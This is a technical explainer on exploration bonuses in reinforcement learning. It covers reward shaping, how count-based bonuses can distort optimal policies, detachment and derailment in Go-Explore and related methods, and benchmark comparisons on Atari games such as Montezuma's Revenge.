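Suppose the square with the key has a potential of 1 and all other squares have 0. With a γ of 0.99, stepping onto the key's square adds 0.99 to the reward and stepping off it subtracts 1. The subtraction comes one step later, so discounting shrinks it to 0.99 and the two changes cancel. The agent therefore gains nothing by stepping on and off repeatedly. Over a long run, all such changes cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't influence, so the best policy stays the same.

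*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change except rescaling the game's own reward can make a worse policy score highest. In one well-known case, researchers taught an agent to ride a bicycle and rewarded it for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop, because it was rewarded for the progress it made on each lap and not penalized for riding away again.

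A count-based bonus has the same problem, because the agent earns a reward for entering a rarely visited square but loses nothing when it leaves. Malegaonkar and colleagues point out that E3B and NovelD aren't potential-based either, so both can change the optimal policy.

The size of the effect depends on the count and on how far away the next points are. Suppose a jump takes one extra step and touches a state that the agent can reach only by jumping. If the agent is about to collect a one-point reward and γ is 0.99, it loses 0.01 by delaying. A bonus of 0.05/√N exceeds that loss until N reaches 25. If the reward is still 100 steps away, discounting reduces its value to 0.37, so the loss is only 0.0037 and the bonus exceeds it until N reaches about 187. The agent is therefore most easily distracted where the game's rewards are far apart, which is also where designers most often add a bonus.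 With lifetime counts, the bonus eventually falls below the loss, but with episodic counts, the bonus for the first jump of each episode always exceeds it.

Ecoffet and colleagues saw this kind of behaviour in videos of agents trained with exploration bonuses, including one trained with random network distillation. The agents turned off into dead ends, or jumped often to touch places they could reach only by jumping, although neither earned points. The policies from Go-Explore's second phase moved efficiently, because that phase trains on the game's reward alone and discounting favours shorter routes. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that other methods could also drop the bonus once it is no longer needed.

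This should remove wasted movement from the finished agent. It can't supply information that the bonus led the agent to pass up.

### The alarm that a bonus-seeking agent doesn't inspect

Scott Viteri, Laura Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Clark Barrett construct such a case in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (October 2026). A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first action puts the machine permanently into one of two modes. In inspection mode, the agent learns from its first observation whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays off. In play mode, the agent doesn't learn this, but the display stays on and responds to each button press with a digit and a random color. In both modes, the agent sees at every second step whether the alarm is ringing.

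The agent learns nothing from the display, because it already knows the rule that produces the digits and colors. After inspecting the machine, it could generate equally good display outputs by itself. If it chose play mode instead, it can't generate the report it missed, because however long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring later or never ring at all. Inspection is therefore strictly better by Viteri and colleagues' criterion, which compares policies by how well their records can stand in for the records of other policies.

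The count-based bonus favors play mode. Each observation has one of four labels, 0 to 3, and the agent earns 1/√(N + 1) for a label that has occurred N times before. In inspection mode, the dark display and the silent alarm both give label 0. Only the first report and the ring of the alarm can give other labels. Over 64 steps in this mode, the agent earns at most about 16.4: 14.4 for 62 observations of label 0 and no more than 1 for each of the other two observations.

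In play mode, the agent can keep pressing the button for the higher digit. The display then switches at random between labels 2 and 3, while the silent alarm gives label 0. After 64 steps, the agent has seen labels 2 and 3 about 16 times each and label 0 about 31 times, for a total bonus of roughly 23. Viteri and colleagues prove that for every horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the total bonus skips the inspection. They chose 64 because it makes the proof convenient, so this may also be true at shorter horizons.

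The other settings in this section don't fix the fault, because the bonus rewards variety among the labels and the display produces more of it. Changing β multiplies both totals by the same number, so play mode still earns more. With 1/(N + 1) instead of the square root, play mode earns about 11 and inspection at most 6.7.

The result also limits what follows from the link between pseudo-counts and information gain, because a pseudo-count bonus can be large even when there is little to learn. The link implies only that little is left to learn when the bonus is small. Bellemare and colleagues took this link to suggest that a pseudo-count bonus explores at least as much as a bonus for information gain. When Viteri and colleagues rewarded the agent for information about the alarm, inspection was the best choice over every finite horizon.

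The theorem applies only to policies that maximise the bonus exactly, so an agent that is still learning might inspect the machine by chance. It also covers only one count model, with a β of 1 and without the 0.01 that Bellemare and colleagues add to the count. Over an unlimited horizon the preference disappears, because every policy earns an infinite total bonus and an average bonus per step that tends to zero.

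## When the bonus runs out and the agent loses the frontier

A count-based bonus is designed to fall towards zero in states the agent has visited often. Once an agent has crossed a room 10,000 times, it learns almost nothing from crossing it again, and its behaviour there should depend on the game's own points. This decline, called bonus exhaustion, causes trouble when the only way to an unexplored area leads through exhausted states. The agent may then stop going that way, although a full bonus remains just beyond the last state it reached. Losing a known frontier in this way is called detachment.

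### Two mazes

*Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2018) explains detachment with an imaginary agent that starts every episode between the entrances to two mazes.

1. By chance, the agent starts with the west maze. New squares earn a bonus, so it learns to go further and further in, until it can cross about half of the maze.
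2. The agent still takes some random actions. At some point these lead it into the east maze, where every square is new.
3. The bonus draws the agent through the whole east maze. Meanwhile its neural network trains on eastern experience and loses what it had learned about the west. This kind of loss is known as catastrophic forgetting.
4. The east maze is now exhausted. The second half of the west maze still has its full bonus, but the first half earns almost nothing and the agent no longer knows the way through it.

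The counts are all correct at the end of this story, so a better hash code or density model wouldn't help.

In their 2018 post, the Go-Explore team hypothesized that detachment is a major weakness of exploration bonuses. In the first Go-Explore paper, Ecoffet and colleagues suggested that detachment and derailment are among the root causes of failure, and they labeled the two-maze figure hypothetical. By 2021, they hypothesized that the two were the main impediment to effective exploration.

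Go-Explore's high scores are consistent with this idea but don't confirm it, because the algorithm differs from a bonus-driven agent in several ways. The 2021 paper includes a closer comparison, in which a simulated robot arm has to put an object on a shelf. A count-based agent that used the same cells as Go-Explore found only a fraction of them, even with 50 times as much training. But Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this to derailment, since the agent never learned to grasp the object reliably.

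### Why a planner would go back

Not every agent would lose the west maze. Suppose two corridors, each four squares long, lead west and east from the starting square, and an episode lasts four steps. The agent has taken every step in both corridors 100 times, except the last step west, which is a jump across a gap that it has never tried. With the bonus from the maze example, each familiar step earns 0.005, and the first jump would earn 0.5.

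An agent that plans with a remembered model, as MBIE-EB does, goes west. The model contains the jump as an action with a count of zero, so the plan includes its full bonus and carries that value back to the start. With a γ of 0.99, going west is worth

0.005 + 0.99 × 0.005 + 0.99² × 0.005 + 0.99³ × 0.5 ≈ 0.50

and going east is worth about 0.02. The exhausted squares on the way hardly matter, and neither does the time since the agent was last there.

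An agent without such a model learns only from rewards it has received. This agent has never received the bonus for the jump, so its estimate for going west covers only the three familiar steps.

| Agent | Value of going west | Value of going east |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with a remembered model | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| Learns only from bonuses received | 0.015 | 0.020 |

The agent goes east, away from the only large bonus left. With a perfect memory, running out of bonus would only delay its discovery of the new square. Each trip east would lower the eastern bonus a little more, and after about 76 more trips the west would look better again. The agent would then walk back to the gap, where a single random jump is enough to find the new square.

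A network that has since trained only on eastern trips may have forgotten both its estimate for the west and how to get there. In a corridor of four squares, the agent could soon find the way again by chance. If the route requires 20 correct choices between two actions, random play succeeds about once in a million attempts, and the bonus no longer guides the agent along the route. Detachment therefore requires a learner that gets the bonus only on arrival and also forgets what it learned earlier.

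### A fast density model and a slow value network

The pseudo-count agent in Montezuma's Revenge was a learner of this kind. It used a DQN, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. Bellemare and colleagues note that this network learned much more slowly than the density model. The density model registers each visit immediately, so most of the bonus for a new place can be gone after one visit, while the network may need many more visits to learn the way there. Bellemare and colleagues suggest designing the two to match, but leave this to future work.

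Part of the delay comes from the usual update rule, which passes rewards back one step at a time. It moves the estimate for each action towards the one-step target:

reward + γ × (highest estimate in the next state)

Suppose the agent reaches a new square at the end of a 20-step route and earns a bonus of 0.5. If the program updates each step's estimate once per trip, in order, the first trip changes only the estimate for the last step. The second trip also changes the estimate for the step before it. The bonus doesn't affect the estimate for the first step until the 20th trip, when it has dropped to about 0.011.

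The agent's mixed Monte Carlo update speeds this up, because its target includes the Monte Carlo return, the discounted total of the rewards that followed. In general form, the new target is

(1 − w) × (one-step target) + w × (Monte Carlo return)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. If w is 0.1, the new square adds about 0.04 to the target for the first step after a single trip.

Bellemare and colleagues explain that without the mixed-target update, the network seemed unable to maintain good value estimates. That looks like forgetting, but it isn't direct evidence of detachment. The update also improved the results of agents that had no bonus to exhaust.

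Their maps of the agent's "known world" can't settle this either, because they show every room the agent entered at least once. A room it found and later lost looks the same as one it still visited.

To detect detachment, a designer can log when the agent last entered each room. If the agent stops visiting a room whose neighbours are still unexplored, it may have detached. The average bonus is less useful, because it is close to zero both when the agent has explored everything and when it can no longer find its way to the unexplored rooms. In a game, the designer can check by loading a saved state from the abandoned room and letting the agent play on. If the agent soon earns large bonuses, the room was still on the frontier.

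### Two locks

*PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) tested agents in an environment where the first action leads to one of two "combination locks", each a chain of H steps. At every step, one of ten actions leads onwards and the other nine lead to a dead end with no reward. Each correct step carries a penalty of 1/H of a point, so getting through a lock loses the agent about one point. One lock ends in a reward of 5 and the other in a reward of 2. The agent can't tell which is which without reaching both ends.

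The experiment compared three agents. The first used PPO, a common algorithm that improves a policy using recent experience and then discards that experience. The second added the bonus from random network distillation (RND) to PPO, and the third used PC-PG, the method the paper proposes. All three received an exact description of the current lock, position and time step. The table shows how often each agent succeeded in 20 runs.

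| Agent | H = 2 | H = 5 | H = 10 | H = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO with RND bonus | 75% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| PC-PG | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without a bonus, the agent learned to head for a dead end quickly, which avoids the penalty for further steps. With the RND bonus, it got through the longer locks but found the larger reward only about half the time, as you would expect if it picked a lock at random and never tried the other. A visit map from one run shows this. The agent explored one lock to the end, its policy soon became almost fixed, and it didn't go back to explore the other.

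This is good evidence that an agent with a bonus can fail to return to an unexplored branch, but weaker evidence that an exhausted bonus causes the failure. After finding the smaller reward, the agent could earn a net point in every episode by repeating the same route, so the game's own reward also favored staying. RND's bonus is also based on prediction error instead of visit counts, although it shrinks with familiarity in much the same way.

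### Four corridors and seven rooms

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BeBold*, an early version of the NovelD method, removed the game's reward altogether. Their agent could enter four corridors from the same starting point, and only the bonus guided it. The table gives the number of visits to each corridor in thousands, averaged over four runs, with the standard deviation between runs. (The text of the paper puts the length of training at 600 episodes, while the caption of its table gives 3,000.)

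| Bonus | 40 squares | 10 squares | 30 squares | 10 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/N, exact counts | 66 ± 28 | 8 ± 8 | 23 ± 35 | 13 ± 18 |
| RND | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 70 ± 53 | 0.2 ± 0.07 | 26 ± 44 |
| BeBold, exact counts | 26 ± 2 | 28 ± 8 | 25 ± 6 | 29 ± 9 |

With the ordinary count bonus, the agent concentrated on about two of the four corridors. Zhang and colleagues explain that the longest corridor has the largest bonus at first, so the agent keeps going there until it has used up the bonus, then moves to the second longest. As the counts there rise, the first corridor becomes the better choice again, and the agent alternates between the two instead of exploring the others. The network's random starting values also influenced which corridors the agent preferred, which helps explain the large differences between runs.

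This case differs somewhat from the two-maze example. Here the agent does return to places it knows, and it neglects those it has hardly tried. Total visits also don't show how far the agent went down each corridor, so we can't tell from them whether it abandoned a frontier halfway. They do show that an agent with exact counts can still explore very unevenly.

Like the later NovelD, BeBold pays only for first visits within an episode. For a step from s to s′, the bonus is

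max(1/N(s′) − 1/N(s), 0)

where N includes the current visit. For the corridor test, Zhang and colleagues dropped the max, so steps to more familiar squares could earn a negative bonus. The terms along a corridor then cancel, except for the first and the last:

1/N(last square) − 1/N(starting square)

With BeBold, an agent that has been at the start 100 times gets a total bonus of 0.99 for its first full trip down any corridor, whether the corridor has 10 squares or 40. With the ordinary bonus, the total would be 10 or 40. BeBold therefore removes the advantage of long corridors, and the agent spread its visits almost evenly among the corridors.

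In a second test, an agent had to explore seven rooms connected by doors. The RND agent was the first to enter the second room, but it was still stuck in the fifth after 9.8 million steps. The BeBold agent had explored all seven after 4.6 million. Maps of the bonus show that RND was slow because, as the agent explored a new room, the bonus there fell below the bonus in the previous room. The agent then turned back, and the same thing happened in reverse. An agent can apparently neglect its frontier even when there is no second maze to explore.

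BeBold makes the agent less likely to leave one frontier for another, but it doesn't help an agent that has already forgotten the way. In the two-corridor example, the squares on the way to the gap all have the same count, so the BeBold bonus there is zero.

### Bringing the bonus back

If no bonus remains to lead the agent back to the frontier, the program could let the bonus grow back over time. Ecoffet and colleagues object that the agent might then repeat the whole cycle. In the two-corridor example, if the program sets all counts back to zero, each first visit earns 0.5 again, even in places the agent explored before the reset. A full trip east is then worth 1.97, and a trip west as far as the gap is worth 1.49. An agent that hasn't discovered the jump will still prefer the east, where there is nothing left to find.

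Counts that restart with each episode give the agent a lasting reason to practise known routes, which should reduce forgetting. But the eastern corridor still earns the agent a larger bonus than the western one in every episode, and only lifetime counts record that the agent visited the eastern corridor in earlier episodes.

BeBold therefore uses lifetime counts to set the size of the bonus and episode counts to limit how often the agent can collect it. When Zhang and colleagues added the once-per-episode rule to RND, the agent solved a task with seven rooms and a medium-sized task with a locked door. It still failed on larger versions of both, which BeBold solved. The rule stops an agent from collecting the same bonus by pacing back and forth, but the agent also needs some incentive to move beyond the region it has explored.

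The designer could also give the agent a permanent bonus for being near the frontier. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026) tried a similar reward for a different purpose, collecting useful data without straying too far from familiar states. When the reward depended only on closeness to the boundary of the familiar region, the agent gathered around a few states there. It covered much more of the boundary when a second reward term encouraged movement along it. The visit maps come from only three runs in each setting, but the failure makes sense because an agent with a permanent bonus at the frontier has no reason to go anywhere else.

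### Keeping old experience

Another approach is to reduce forgetting with a replay buffer, which stores past steps so that the network can keep training on them. Experience from the west then continues to shape the network's estimates while the agent is in the east. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that this could prevent detachment in theory. But they argue, without having tested it, that the buffer would have to be very large in practice and that large buffers make training less stable.

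The buffer's size matters because a full buffer discards its oldest contents first. If it has room for a million steps, then after a million steps in the east it contains none from the west. An unlimited buffer can keep the agent from forgetting the route to the gap, but it stores only what the agent has done, so it contains no reward for the jump. The agent would know how to go west but have little reason to.

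### Keeping old policies

PC-PG, the method that succeeded in every run on the locks, adds each newly trained policy to a collection called the policy cover. It trains the next policy starting from states that the earlier ones reach, so exploration can continue from old frontiers even if the newest network can no longer reach them. The bonus has the same form as E3B's, but PC-PG calculates it from the experience of the whole collection, so it is highest in states that none of the earlier policies visited much.

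On the locks, the policies in the cover together visited both chains almost evenly, although individual policies did not. Over 10 million steps in mazes without game reward, PC-PG visited a much larger share of the locations than PPO with the RND bonus.

The cover still depends on the state representation. In the lock experiments, the list of numbers describing each state included which lock the agent was in. If that list had left out the lock, exploring one lock would have used up the bonus in the other, leaving no bonus to train a policy for the second lock.

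### Keeping a list of places

Go-Explore instead chooses where to explore next from an archive of cells. It may favor some cells heavily, but it never gives any cell a probability of zero, so the western gap can still be chosen however long the agent spends in the east.

The program may still take a long time to choose the cell at the gap. If the archive holds 10,000 equally likely cells, the program chooses that cell about once in 10,000 rounds. The rules for favoring promising cells are meant to shorten this wait, and Ecoffet and colleagues report that the rules improved on uniform choice in preliminary tests.

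An archive can also lose a frontier by replacing the state stored in a cell. The program does this when the agent reaches a known cell with a higher score or in fewer steps. Suppose the cells in the nine-square room record only the agent's square, and picking up the key earns no points. If the agent first reaches the locked door with the key and later finds a shorter route that skips it, the program keeps the state without the key and discards the one from which the agent could have opened the door. Cells that also record whether the agent has the key prevent this.

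Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober (2026), in *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, criticise Go-Explore for relying on domain-specific rules. Their method, SIERL, lists frontier states and actions from the replay buffer. At the start of each episode, it picks one as a sub-goal, and a policy trained to reach many goals tries to get there. The agent then continues towards the task's main goal.

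When the agent enters a state for the first time, the program puts all the available actions on the list, including those it hasn't tried. In the two-corridor example, the jump would be on the list from the agent's first arrival at the gap, with no need for a bonus on the way. To decide when a state is familiar enough to leave the frontier, SIERL multiplies a score for every state on the route:

F = N₁/(N₁ + 1) × N₂/(N₂ + 1) × … × Nₖ/(Nₖ + 1)

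Here N₁ to Nₖ are the visit counts of the states along the route. With 100 visits to each state, a route of three states has a familiarity of 0.97, while a route of 100 states has only 0.37. A distant place therefore stays on the frontier longer, which gives the agent more practice reaching it.

Sotirchos and colleagues report that SIERL outperformed the main alternatives in environments with rare rewards and a limited set of distinct states. But SIERL draws its frontier from the replay buffer, so it may still lose places once the buffer drops them. The agent must also reach each sub-goal within a limited number of steps using its learned policy, so it can fail to reach the frontier even when it has located it correctly.

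## Getting back to the frontier without being thrown off course

In derailment, an agent remembers a frontier where the bonus is still large but rarely reaches it. Ecoffet and colleagues trace this to two layers of exploration. The bonus rewards only states the agent has already reached, so the agent relies on random variation in its actions to find new ones. The bonus then draws it back to the states it has found. But the program also adds random actions on the way back, and any of them can make the character step off a platform or walk into the skull. Unlike a detached agent, a derailed agent still has a bonus to return for and has not forgotten the route.

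### The arithmetic of an exact route

Suppose the frontier is L steps away and every step has to be exactly right. The agent has learned the route, follows the ε-greedy rule and chooses from the 18 actions of the Atari controller. A random action is the right one once in 18 times, so each step goes wrong with a probability of 17ε/18. The agent's chance of arriving is

(1 − 17ε/18)ᴸ

| Length of the route | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
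|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| 100 steps | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.00005 |
| 500 steps | 0.62 | 0.009 | practically 0 |

With an ε of 0.1, the agent completes a 100-step route about once in 20,000 attempts. A larger β wouldn't help, because the agent already rates the right action highest at every step, and the ε-greedy rule overrides that choice equally often however large the bonus is.

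Lowering ε helps the agent reach the frontier, but the agent needs random actions once it arrives. If one particular action at the end of the 100-step route opens the next area, and the agent currently prefers a different one, then with ε at 0.01 it arrives and takes that action about once in 4,600 trips. This is close to the best any fixed rate can achieve. At 0.001 the agent needs about 20,000 trips because it seldom tries anything new, and at 0.1 it needs about 3.7 million because it seldom arrives. An agent that takes no random actions on the way and acts entirely at random after arriving needs 18 trips on average. If the new area requires two such actions in a row, this agent needs 324 trips on average, while the best fixed rate needs more than five million.

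Designers often start training with a high ε and lower it gradually. Ecoffet and colleagues explain that this doesn't solve the problem for a distant frontier, because the agent can't get there reliably until ε is low, and by then it explores very little once there.

Real routes tolerate some errors, so the figures above are a worst case. A character that pauses on a ladder can usually keep climbing. If only 10 of the 100 steps have to be exact, the agent arrives 37% of the time even with an ε of 0.1. A trained policy can also correct its mistakes. The finished agents from Ecoffet and colleagues (2019) completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge 99.8% of the time with sticky actions. The danger is probably greatest near the frontier, where the agent has had the least practice at recovering.

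Agents trained with A3C or PPO sample each action from the policy's probabilities instead of using ε. Ideally, the policy would be almost certain of its action in familiar states and undecided in new ones. But neural networks are often overconfident about inputs unlike their training data, so the policy may be just as certain in a room the agent has never entered. Designers therefore add an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that favors more even probabilities. The bonus makes actions more random along the whole route, so the designer faces the same trade-off as with ε.

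To check for derailment, a designer can run the trained agent once with its usual randomness and once taking its preferred action at every step. If the agent reaches the frontier only in the second test, the randomness is throwing it off course. If it fails in both, it has probably forgotten the route or never learned it.

### A robot arm that touches but seldom grasps

The most direct evidence comes from Ecoffet and colleagues' experiment with a simulated robot arm, which has to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The agent controls nine joints independently and earns a reward only when the object is on the correct shelf. PPO without a bonus found no reward in a billion frames.

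Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves in an exploration phase of 20 million frames. Its cells recorded the gripper's position in cubes half a metre wide, whether the gripper was touching or grasping the object, and whether the object was on the target shelf. For the shelves with doors, the cells also recorded the positions of the door and latch.

The control agent used PPO and earned a bonus of 1/√n for entering the same cells, where n was the number of episodes in which it had entered that cell. It found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore's exploration phase. In the published version of the paper, Ecoffet and colleagues give the length as two billion frames, 100 times as many, with the same result.

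To find out where the control agent got stuck, Ecoffet and colleagues compared its visit counts for touching, grasping and lifting the object in 20 runs. It touched and grasped the object at least once in every run, but in 18 runs the count for grasping was at most a tenth of the count for touching. The gap was smaller in the other two, but in one the agent never lifted the object, and in the other it lifted it less than a tenth as often as it grasped it.

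These counts rule out some other explanations. The agent had discovered grasping, so random actions were enough to find it. The bonus hadn't run out either. The grasping cells often had some of the lowest counts, and a bonus of 1/√n is about 3.2 times as large for a cell with a tenth of the visits. The choice of cells can't explain the difference from Go-Explore, because both agents used the same cells.

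The comparison didn't vary the random actions, so the experiment doesn't show that they caused the failure. Grasping is hard to learn, and PPO discards its experience after each update, so a few lucky grasps may have taught the agent too little even if random actions hadn't interfered. An agent also has to touch an object before it can grasp it, so any agent that is still learning will have a lower count for grasping than for touching. Ecoffet and colleagues themselves write of "possible derailment" when they describe the counts.

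Go-Explore also had an easier task during exploration, because once it had grasped the object by chance, it could reload that moment instead of learning to repeat the grasp. A cleaner test would train the control agent with several levels of randomness, or start some of its episodes with the object already in the gripper.

### Restoring a state or replaying the route

An agent that loads a saved simulator state returns to the frontier directly, so exploratory actions can't throw it off course on the way. From there, the Go-Explore agent takes up to 100 random actions in an Atari game and 30 in the robot task. In Atari, each action has a 95% chance of repeating the previous one, so the agent tends to repeat an action for about 20 steps, long enough to cross part of a room.

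If the game is deterministic, the program can also return by replaying a stored list of actions from the start. Ecoffet and colleagues stored both the actions and the state, but returned by restoring the state because this cut the number of simulated steps at least tenfold.

Both methods leave the problem of noise for later. The stored actions work only if everything happens exactly as it did the first time, so Go-Explore's second phase has to turn them into a policy that works despite noise. Training starts near the end of the route, and the starting point moves back as the agent improves. On Montezuma's Revenge, this succeeded in only 40% of attempts when training used a single route that completed the first level, but in all five attempts when it used ten routes from separate runs.

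### Learning to walk back

An agent can also return by using a trained policy. In policy-based Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2021, the program still chooses a cell from the archive, but the agent has to reach it by playing. A neural network receives the current screen and a goal cell and outputs the actions.

In early tests the network did poorly when the goal was a distant cell, so the program gives it the cells along the best known route as goals, one at a time. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each goal it reaches on the way and 3 for the last. It may take shortcuts, because reaching any of the next ten cells on the route counts as success. Some copies of the agent also replay stored routes so the network can learn from rare successes.

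The program adjusts the randomness of the policy according to the agent's progress. It knows how many steps the stored route took to get to the next cell. If the agent takes longer, the program divides the network's raw action scores by

1 + (0.01 × steps overdue)²

before converting them to probabilities. A larger divisor makes the probabilities more even. For example, the network might give one action a probability of 99% and divide the remaining 1% equally among the other 17. At 100 steps overdue, the divisor is 2 and the favored action's probability falls to 71%. At 200 steps overdue, the divisor is 5 and the probability is 21%. The agent thus gets extra randomness only when it is stuck.

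Ecoffet and colleagues tested this version with sticky actions throughout training. The table compares its average scores with those of the version that restores states.

| | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best earlier agent | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore with a learned return policy | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Go-Explore with restored states | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |

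Both Go-Explore versions used hand-picked features for their cells, which most of the best earlier agents lacked. The features alone don't seem to explain the gain, because Ecoffet and colleagues cite another team's count-based agent that used such features and scored only 12,240 on Montezuma's Revenge. The gap between the two versions is harder to interpret because they differed in cell size and training length, and the scores with a learned return policy were still rising when training ended.

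After arriving, the agent either took random actions or used its policy to head for further goals, with equal probability. The two strategies found new cells equally fast at first, but as the policy improved, it eventually found over four times as many cells as random actions did in both games. An agent that has learned to jump over one skull can use that skill again in the next room, while random actions get past each skull only by chance.

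The agent also found about twice as many new cells on its way back to known ones as it did through random actions after arriving, so straying from the route sometimes helped it explore.

### Switching exploration after arrival on and off

Go-Explore combines an archive, a way of returning and a period of exploration after each return, so its scores don't show how much each part contributes. *First Go, then Post-Explore* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2022) tests the exploration after returning separately. The agent picks a place it has visited before and tries to reach it with a learned policy. The experiment compares two versions that differ only in whether the episode ends on arrival or after the agent has taken some random actions from there.

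The experiments used three small grid worlds, a simulated robot arm and a U-shaped maze. Performance was measured by how well the agent could reach places throughout the environment when it took no random actions, rather than by points. Steps taken after arrival counted toward the length of training, so the agent that explored after arriving got no extra training.

Exploring after arrival improved the results in all five environments. After 200,000 steps in a grid of four connected rooms, the agent that kept going had thoroughly explored three rooms and reached the fourth, while the agent that stopped on arrival had barely entered the last room. In the robot task and the U-shaped maze, the two versions performed about equally at the beginning and end of training. Yang and colleagues explain that an agent can't explore after arrival until it has learned to arrive, and that the extra exploration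 stops helping once the agent has found everything.

The benefit in the grid worlds didn't depend on visit counts. Yang and colleagues describe a rule that favors rarely visited places as goals, but the settings they list for these environments make all known places equally likely to be chosen.

The experiment provides little evidence about derailment, because neither version removes the random actions on the way. Yang and colleagues tested random-action rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 in the four-room grid. Comparing these could have shown whether more randomness made arrival less likely, but they report only the average over the three rates.

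### When there is no saved state to load

After Go-Explore was first announced in 2018, researchers debated whether an agent should be allowed to load saved states. A robot in a real kitchen, for example, can't go back to the moment when it first grasped a cup.

Ecoffet and colleagues reply that in some problems only the finished agent has to cope with chance events, while in others the agent must cope with them as it learns. They expect most applications to be of the first kind for the foreseeable future, because engineers usually train in a simulator first to avoid learning directly on a robot, which is slow and can be dangerous. They see no reason in principle to avoid loading saved states if the simulator allows it, as long as the final policy is reliable. They propose separate benchmarks for the two kinds of problem.

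This is a fair defence of the method, but the original comparison was still uneven. As they acknowledge, most competing agents had to deal with randomness throughout training, while Go-Explore did so only in the second phase.

Ecoffet and colleagues answer this complaint with the version that uses a learned return policy. They take its scores as evidence that Go-Explore's success isn't due merely to saved states. However, they tested that version only with hand-picked features, and the version that worked from shrunken frames relied on saved states. These results therefore don't show how well Go-Explore would do on these games without either aid.

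In some environments, no method can reliably return the agent to the frontier. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of poker, where no sequence of actions reliably produces a hand with two aces.

### The busy highway

Even in a simulator, loading saved states can lead the agent to a bad solution. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a robot that has to cross a busy highway. The traffic is different in every episode and never leaves a safe gap. An overpass some distance away is slower but reliable.

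Suppose the highway has eight lanes and the robot has an even chance of surviving each one. It would cross all eight only once in 256 attempts, on average. But if the program saves the state after every lane, the robot can retry each lane without recrossing the earlier ones. It then needs about two attempts per lane, or 16 in total, to put a complete route across the highway in the archive. Because this route is shorter than the one over the bridge, the program keeps it and discards the bridge route, which is the better solution.

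The second phase would then have to train a policy to follow a route that worked only by luck. More training might not help, because each new traffic pattern would need its own lucky sequence of moves, and the robot couldn't work out which sequence to use from what it can see.

An agent that returns by its own policy is less likely to make this mistake, since it has to cross in new traffic every time. The program could also record how often the agent succeeds in reaching each cell, and replace a reliable route with a shorter one only once the shorter one is reliable too. If the program uses saved states, it could repeat the whole exploration phase with different random events and see which routes recur. Ecoffet and colleagues leave all this to future research because they didn't need it for their games. The mistake wasn't a serious problem with the robot arm either, where the second phase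 produced a reliable policy in 198 of 200 runs.

### Recent methods that return first

Researchers still use the idea of returning before exploring. In 2025, Rudakov and colleagues' graph-based agent for ARC-AGI-3 returned by following known routes without taking random actions.

SIERL, a method by Sotirchos and colleagues, uses a learned policy to send the agent to the frontier. When choosing a destination, it compromises by somewhat favoring the more familiar places on the frontier, which the agent is more likely to reach. It also considers the estimated cost of getting to each place and of continuing from there to the task's main goal.

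When a SIERL agent on its way to the frontier comes across a state it has visited at most once, it may also give up its planned destination and head for the main goal from there. Loading saved states or following a route without random actions would rule out such accidental finds.

Sotirchos and colleagues also describe earlier methods that separate the two stages. One, LEAF, learns a compact map of the environment, travels to the edge of the known region, and acts randomly only beyond it. Another, PEG, uses a learned model of the environment to predict which destinations will lead to new states. PEG's designer doesn't have to write a rule for choosing destinations, but the agent depends on the model's predictions about places it hasn't seen.

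## Testing whether a bonus helps

Most of the methods described so far became known for their results on Montezuma's Revenge. A high score there shows that an agent found its way through one maze, but the score may be due less to the bonus than to the learning algorithm, the amount of play or the choice of settings.

Researchers usually tune a bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and then try the same settings on a few other games. A large β does unusually little harm in Montezuma's Revenge. The game gives no points for long stretches, so the agent loses little by pursuing the bonus, and a new room often brings it closer to a key or a jewel. The same β may be much too large in a game that gives points every few seconds. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, suspect that tuning on Montezuma's Revenge favors agents that explore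 too much for other games.

Published scores are also hard to compare. The original RND agent trained on 1.97 billion frames, and the original pseudo-count agent on 100 million. If RND scores higher, the reason may be the bonus, a different learning algorithm or nearly twenty times as much training.

### Four bonuses on one learner

Ali Taïga and colleagues removed most of these differences by testing four bonuses on the same agent, Rainbow. Rainbow is a successor to DQN that learns from several steps of reward at once, estimates the distribution of possible returns, and trains more often on stored steps whose outcomes it predicted badly.

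Two of the bonuses were pseudo-counts, one from CTS and one from PixelCNN. The third was RND, and the fourth was the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM). ICM rewards the agent when a network fails to predict the features of the next observation, which are learned by guessing the agent's actions.

Two more agents had no bonus. One followed the ε-greedy rule, with ε falling from 1 to 0.01 over the first million frames. The other used NoisyNets, which adds adjustable random noise to the network's weights.

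The agents played 60 games for 200 million frames each, with sticky actions. The experimenters tuned each bonus for its final score in Montezuma's Revenge, averaged over five runs, and did not change Rainbow's own settings. The table shows how the scores in that game changed over time.

| Exploration method | 50 million frames | 100 million | 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 553 | 780 | 780 |
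| NoisyNets | 2,493 | 2,486 | 2,435 |
| ICM | 1,161 | 2,450 | 2,796 |
| PixelCNN | 2,529 | 4,365 | 4,652 |
| CTS | 2,550 | 5,119 | 5,028 |
| RND | 2,790 | 5,189 | 5,199 |

All four bonuses beat ε-greedy, three of them by a wide margin. The order of those three means little, because scores in this game rise in large steps and vary a lot between runs. RND did no better than the older CTS pseudo-count. Within 100 million frames, both pseudo-count agents had passed the scores in Ostrovski and colleagues' comparison, which allowed 150 million. The density models were the same, so the improvement probably came from the learner.

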